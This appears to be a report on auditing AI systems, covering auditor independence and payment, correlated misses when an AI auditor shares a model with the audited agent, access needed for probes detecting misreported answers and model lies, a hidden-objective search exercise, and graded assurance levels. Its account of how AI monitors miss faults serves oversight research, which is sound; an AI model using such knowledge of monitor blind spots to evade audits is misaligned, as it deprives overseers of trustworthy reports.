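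The EU's Digital Services Act and the Illinois audit law both forbid fees that depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues consider this ban necessary but not sufficient, because an auditor may still believe that future work, or continued access to the company's models, depends on favourable findings. Suppose a developer pays an auditor $500,000 a year regardless of what she reports. If she thinks a harsh report would raise her chance of losing the client from 10 to 40 per cent, that report would cost her $150,000 in expected fees next year, even if the developer never threatens her.

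The best evidence that this pressure changes what auditors write comes from industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, which chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment with a different system. According to 3ie, an organisation that promotes evaluations of development programmes, it covered 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers changed four things for 233 of them:

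- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Independent agencies rechecked a random sample of the auditors' work.
- In the second year, auditors earned a bonus for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. After the reform, auditors reported more truthfully, and far fewer plants passed when they should have failed. The plants with assigned auditors also reduced their pollution.

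This is strong evidence against letting companies choose and pay their auditors, but the researchers made several changes together, so it is unclear whether a central pool would have worked without the rechecks. The rechecks also depended on being able to measure a plant's emissions again. A second auditor could recalculate a hiring tool's impact ratios from the same records. Rechecking a judgement that a model is safe enough to release would be much harder, because two competent auditors might disagree even if neither was paid.

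Other industries offer weaker but similar evidence. Brundage and colleagues say financial auditing had turned into "rubber stamping" before the 2008 crisis. Raji and colleagues warn that certificates for companies' environmental and social conduct can become "cheap talk", partly because the standards are vague. They also cite an audit of the hiring-software company HireVue, where they say the company's control over publication distorted a hired consultant's work.

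### Other ways to pay

Brundage and colleagues list several alternative ways to pay auditors, including through insurers, business customers, a pool run by a regulator, or a levy on the industry. They don't recommend one yet because there is little evidence about which works best, but they wanted progress by the end of 2026.

Insurers have a financial reason to assess AI systems carefully, since an insurer that underestimates a risk loses money, but this covers only harms that lead to claims. If a credit model wrongly refuses thousands of people who never find out and never sue, the insurer loses nothing and has no reason to pay an auditor to look for them. Business customers also have less reason to look for such harms, since a bank loses less from wrong refusals than from bad loans.

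A levy avoids this problem if a public body decides what to audit. The levy could also be very small. If the largest AI developers had combined revenues of $100 billion, a levy of 0.01 per cent would raise $10 million a year, enough for ten audits at $1 million each.

A regulator would still have to assign the auditors. Random assignment worked in Gujarat because any competent auditor could measure the emissions of any plant. In AI audits, an expert in biological risks can't replace an expert in cybersecurity, so the regulator would have to choose at random from a short list of teams with the right skills, or assemble a team from several firms.

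Auditors may also hope for a job at a company they audit, so Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods (often called cooling-off periods). They also want audit firms to avoid depending on any one client and to keep consulting separate from auditing. But a long waiting period could discourage good engineers from becoming auditors, and the field is already small. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialist organisations employ only a few hundred people to evaluate the safety of frontier AI.

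### Who controls the equipment

An auditor with an independent income may still need computers, data and model access that someone else can withdraw. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve African evaluation projects and three joint tests by an international network of government AI safety institutes. In a 2025 test of AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the test, and the published documents don't show Kenya running any of the models.

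As Adan and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't prove that Kenya could not have run them. But across the twelve African projects, evaluators who designed their own tests without controlling the resources to run them never had more than partial independence. This is partly true by definition, since Adan and colleagues count an evaluator as independent only if she can run and repeat her tests. The definition is still sensible, because an auditor who can't repeat a test after an embarrassing result depends on the company to let her back in. A levy should therefore pay for her computing power as well as her salary.

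### When the auditor shares a model with the auditee

AI agents can produce far more records than people can read, so auditors have started using AI agents to read them, as the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach did. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) works out how much an auditing agent adds when it tends to make the same mistakes as the agent it audits.

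Let pA be the chance that the audited system misses a fault, and pB the chance that the auditor misses it. The correlation ρ (rho) measures how closely their misses coincide. At 0, knowing that the system missed a fault tells you nothing about whether the auditor missed it too. The chance that both miss a fault is:

pA·pB + ρ√(pA(1 − pA)pB(1 − pB))

The product pA·pB is the chance that two unrelated reviewers both miss the fault. The rest of the formula adds the overlap between reviewers who resemble each other. If both miss 20 per cent of faults:

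| Correlation | Calculation | Chance that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0 | 0.04 + 0 × 0.16 | 0.04 |
| ρ = 0.5 | 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 | 0.12 |
| ρ = 1 | 0.04 + 1 × 0.16 | 0.20 |

In a batch of 1,000 faults, the audited system misses 200. An auditor whose errors are uncorrelated with the system's would miss 40 of those, a half-correlated auditor would miss 120, and a perfectly correlated one would miss all 200.

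Adding more auditors of the same kind helps little. Averaging the judgments of n auditors whose errors have a correlation of ρ between each pair is only as accurate as averaging those of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent auditors. At a correlation of 0.5, ten auditors are equivalent to 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to slightly fewer than 2.

Nobody has yet measured these correlations for real audits. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were together worth roughly two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. Those judges were rating text, and the errors of auditors looking for faults might be more or less correlated. Still, the result suggests that buying models from different companies reduces shared errors much less than one might expect.

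People make correlated mistakes too. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared 27 versions of a program that programmers had written independently from the same specification. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Some problems are hard for everyone, so an auditor with nothing in common with the auditee may still miss the same faults.

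A fixed program avoids some of these shared errors. Suppose an AI agent checks invoices against purchase orders and delivery records and overlooks a duplicate invoice. A rule that compares order numbers and amounts can catch the duplicate whichever model the agent uses. But the rule will find only what someone wrote it to look for, and it can miss the same invoice if it reads the same incomplete data as the agent.

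### Grading independence

Professional codes usually treat auditors as either independent or not. Ghanem and Al-Bander would instead give every audit of an AI agent three scores from 0 to 3, for who controls the auditor, what technology the auditor shares with the auditee, and how hard it would be to alter the evidence:

| Score | Control of the auditor | Shared technology | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
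| 0 | The auditee reviews itself | Same model, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | Different model version, but some shared tools, safeguards or hosting | Logs the agent can't alter but its provider can |
| 2 | An outside firm that the auditee pays | Different vendor, model family and tools | Signed logs whose later alteration an outside witness could reveal |
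| 3 | An auditor whom a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared AI component, and a separate route to the data | Records from hardware that can prove which software produced them |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three scores, because one serious weakness is enough to produce an undeserved clean report, and an average would hide it. For example, an audit would get a grade of 0 if a regulator appointed and paid the auditor (3) but she used the auditee's own model (0) to read the agent's own account of its work (0).

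If a company won't reveal which model its system uses, the score for shared technology can't exceed 1. This is a good rule because a company could otherwise improve its grade by withholding that information.

Grading an audit by its weakest score gives a useful warning but hides what the weakness is. An internal team with a different model and excellent records scores 1, 3 and 3, while a regulator's auditor with a different model but ordinary provider logs scores 3, 3 and 1. Both audits get a grade of 1, but the internal team might hesitate to report problems, while the regulator's auditor might lack the reliable records needed to find them. It is also unclear whether a 2 for control is worth as much as a 2 for evidence. Ghanem and Al-Bander accept both points and want auditors to publish all three scores along with the grade.

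Even a record with the top score for evidence may be incomplete. A company that verifies public web pages applied the scheme to its own records and had to exclude 82 of 3,413 addresses because its software might not have read the whole page. For 74 of them, the software had stopped reading exactly at its size limit. A digital signature on such a record would be valid even though the record covered only the beginning of the page. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore ask auditors to state whether each observation finished, which population it came from and what they left out. The first transcripts that OpenAI gave its outside investigators would have needed such a note because they covered only about 30 per cent of the agents' activity.

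### Where the 5.9 per cent comes from

Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated, from assumed values rather than measurements, that a conventional internal audit of an AI agent finds and reports only 5.9 per cent of the faults it could in principle detect.

In this audit, an internal team uses a second agent from the same model family and relies on the provider's logs. The calculation assumes that each agent misses 10 per cent of faults, that 90 per cent of the auditing agent's misses have a cause it shares with the audited agent, and that the team reports 60 per cent of what its agent finds. If the audited agent missed 1,000 faults, the auditing agent would catch about 99 of them and the team would report about 59, or 5.9 per cent of the 1,000.

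Other values that Ghanem and Al-Bander consider plausible give results from 2.0 to 15.7 per cent. The calculation also leaves out false alarms and faults that the human auditors would find themselves. They warn against treating any of their percentages as the expected performance of a real system.

Their comparisons between kinds of audit are more useful, although they rest on similar assumptions. An outside firm that used the auditee's model family and tamper-evident records would find and report 8.9 per cent of faults of the type it handles worst. An internal team with different technology and the best records would find and report 51.6 per cent of the type it handles worst. The exact ratio means little, but a company choosing an auditor should ask which model the auditor uses as well as who employs her.

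Someone could test these assumptions by planting known faults in an agent's work and giving the same records to auditors that use different models. The measured overlap in the faults they missed would replace the assumed correlations. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose a study like this with panels of at least three auditors, because results from pairs can't show whether there are faults that every auditor of the same kind would miss.

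### How much access an auditor needs

In 2024, Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits. In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues published an experiment on the narrower question of how much extra access improves particular audits, and whether an auditor could use more data or computing power instead.

They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors. They then varied three resources:

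- **Access.** The probe saw only the model's answer, or also its raw score or word probabilities, or also its internal layers, starting with the one nearest the output.
- **Data.** The probe got more or fewer queries and answers.
- **Compute.** The probe had more or fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers that a neural network learns.

They ran each combination 64 times on three tasks:

| Task | Models audited | Data | Probe parameters |
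|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Tell whether a reported answer is the model's real answer to a query | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 500 to 100,000 |
| Tell whether a language model's reply is a lie | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model | about 1,200 to 30,000 |

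For the **fairness gap**, access mattered least, reducing the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. Larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's answers, which a black-box auditor can already see. She mainly needs more answers, because a gap between two small groups may be due to chance, as in New York's bias audits.

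Goyal and colleagues scored probes for detecting misreported answers by how often they ranked a false report as more suspicious than an honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Probes given only the model's final answer stayed at about 0.5 regardless of data or compute. On average, access to the raw score added 0.08, the last internal layer 0.06 and the first layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, but only when the probe had access to more than the final answer.

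The score works the same way for lies. Access to the internal layer nearest the output added 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers, the probes averaged 0.90. With one layer, they reached 0.92 on only 100 transcripts and 0.98 on 3,000. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

Extra data could therefore replace most of the missing access on this task, though on average not quite all. The results also depended on the model. From the text alone, probes scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral. Mistral was also the only model for which more transcripts could fully make up for the missing layers. A regulator that set an access rule after testing Gemma might give auditors of Mistral too little access.

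The probes that scored highly at lie detection were trained on conversations in which someone had instructed the model to deceive. When Goyal and colleagues tested them on other kinds of lie, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with the most data and full access. On one kind, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. More training data usually made results on the other kinds of lie slightly worse, perhaps because the probes learned peculiarities of the original lies. An auditor of a real system won't know in advance what kind of lie to look for.

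### Is black-box access enough?

Goyal and colleagues' fairness result supports only a limited exception to Casper and colleagues' conclusion. In a black-box audit, an auditor can measure a gap between groups if the company reports the model's answers truthfully. The second task suggests that she can't verify that truthfulness from the answers alone. She would need some internal access, or a way to run the model herself.

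She may also want to know why the gap exists. Goyal and colleagues mention an earlier exercise in which four teams looked for a hidden objective in a language model. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found it. The fourth, which could only send queries, did not. But they also cite research in which lie detectors with internal access did only slightly better than those without it.

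The experiment's limits matter for anyone writing an access rule. The classifiers in the first two tasks had only five inputs and learned from artificial data. A real hiring model may use hundreds of inputs, and an auditor can't explore all their combinations with 100 queries. The researchers also knew the right answers when they trained their probes, but a real auditor often doesn't. An auditor might need less access than the experiment suggests if the probe is better, or more if the task is more realistic.

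Access in the experiment also covered a model's calculations, but not training data, internal documents or interviews with staff. None of the three tasks required those, though an audit of how a lender chose its cut-off would.

Still, companies and auditors could use these results to negotiate access. A developer that refuses to reveal every layer could offer only the last one for a lie-detection audit, since nearly all the benefit came from that layer. For a fairness audit, it could keep the internal layers secret and allow many more queries. A law requiring white-box access for every audit would sometimes put trade secrets at risk unnecessarily, but some auditors couldn't answer their questions if the law guaranteed them only black-box access.

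### Four levels of assurance

The four levels that Brundage and colleagues propose, called AI Assurance Levels, differ in how much the auditor checks and how much she takes on trust. They published the forecasts in the last column in January 2026:

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can establish | Feasible when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Usually a few weeks, with black-box access and some internal information | Tests of one system revealed no glaring problem | Already |
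| 2, moderate | Months, with partial internal access, records and interviews | The company followed its stated practices in the areas the auditor sampled | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| 3, high | Several years, with white-box access and authority to examine anything | There are no major undisclosed training runs or serious safety gaps, barring very sophisticated deception | Possibly early 2027, with significant investment |
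| 4, very high | Continuous checks by several separate teams, including checks of hardware | The company is keeping its commitments even if it has tried hard to cheat | Possibly late 2027, with significant investment |

Suppose a developer claims that it never releases a model that has failed a safety test. At level 1, an auditor would read the release policy, interview a few people and test one model. She could report that the policy exists and that she saw nothing to contradict it.

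At level 2, she would also compare test results with release decisions. If 3 of the company's 60 releases had broken the rule and she checked 20 at random, she would miss all 3 about 29 per cent of the time. She would also be relying on the company's list of releases.

At level 3, she would see important release decisions as they happened. She could also compare the company's use of computing power with the models it had disclosed, and should notice if a large model was missing. A reader who suspects the company of tampering with the monitoring would need level 4. Brundage and colleagues intend level 4 for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China, but even then auditors could not rule out a completely new method of evasion.

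The levels describe how well-founded a conclusion is, not whether it is favourable. A level 2 audit could establish with moderate confidence that a company's safeguards are terrible. Level 1 may be enough for a small risk, but a favourable level 1 report on a model that could cause a catastrophe would give little assurance.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. Even several million dollars is a small expense for a company with billions in revenue, so the shortage of qualified people and proven methods probably limits audits more than the cost does.

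Level 3 also requires someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor. An audit that the company pays for, as under the Digital Services Act or the Illinois law, therefore couldn't reach level 3, however much access the auditor had.

### When a finding expires

Companies can change an AI system within days of an audit. Brundage and colleagues want every finding to come with the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how users reach the system. If a condition changes materially, the finding should lapse or drop to a lower level until someone reviews it.

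Different audit findings would lapse at different times. Suppose an auditor reports on 1 March that a bank's AI agent reads payslips correctly in 99 per cent of tests, that loan officers properly review its recommendations, and that the bank's validators are independent of its developers. On 10 April the supplier replaces the model. The payslip result no longer applies, because the auditor tested a different model. Someone should also check the loan officers again, since they may trust the new agent more or find its reasons harder to follow. The finding about the validators still stands.

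Brundage and colleagues propose timing checks according to how quickly the thing being checked changes. Auditors would examine slow-changing areas such as governance once or twice a year, review new releases and serious incidents when they happen, and use automated monitoring for a model's everyday behaviour. At level 2 and above, they would also compare statistical signatures to check that customers are using the same model the auditors tested.

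A yearly audit alone is a poor fit for a system that changes often. If an audit takes three months and the developer updates the model every two weeks, the model will have changed about six times before the auditor reports. A complete new audit after each update would be impractical, so the auditor needs a quick way to find out which conclusions an update affects.

The company should warn the auditor about planned changes, and someone has to decide which changes are material. For a loan or benefits model, a rise in the refusal rate is a reasonable trigger, as Caputo suggests for American agencies. Choosing a trigger is harder for general-purpose models, because an update that makes a chatbot better at programming might have no effect on its medical answers and still make it much more useful to a hacker. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge there is no consensus yet on how large a change in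 a model's abilities should cancel an earlier finding.
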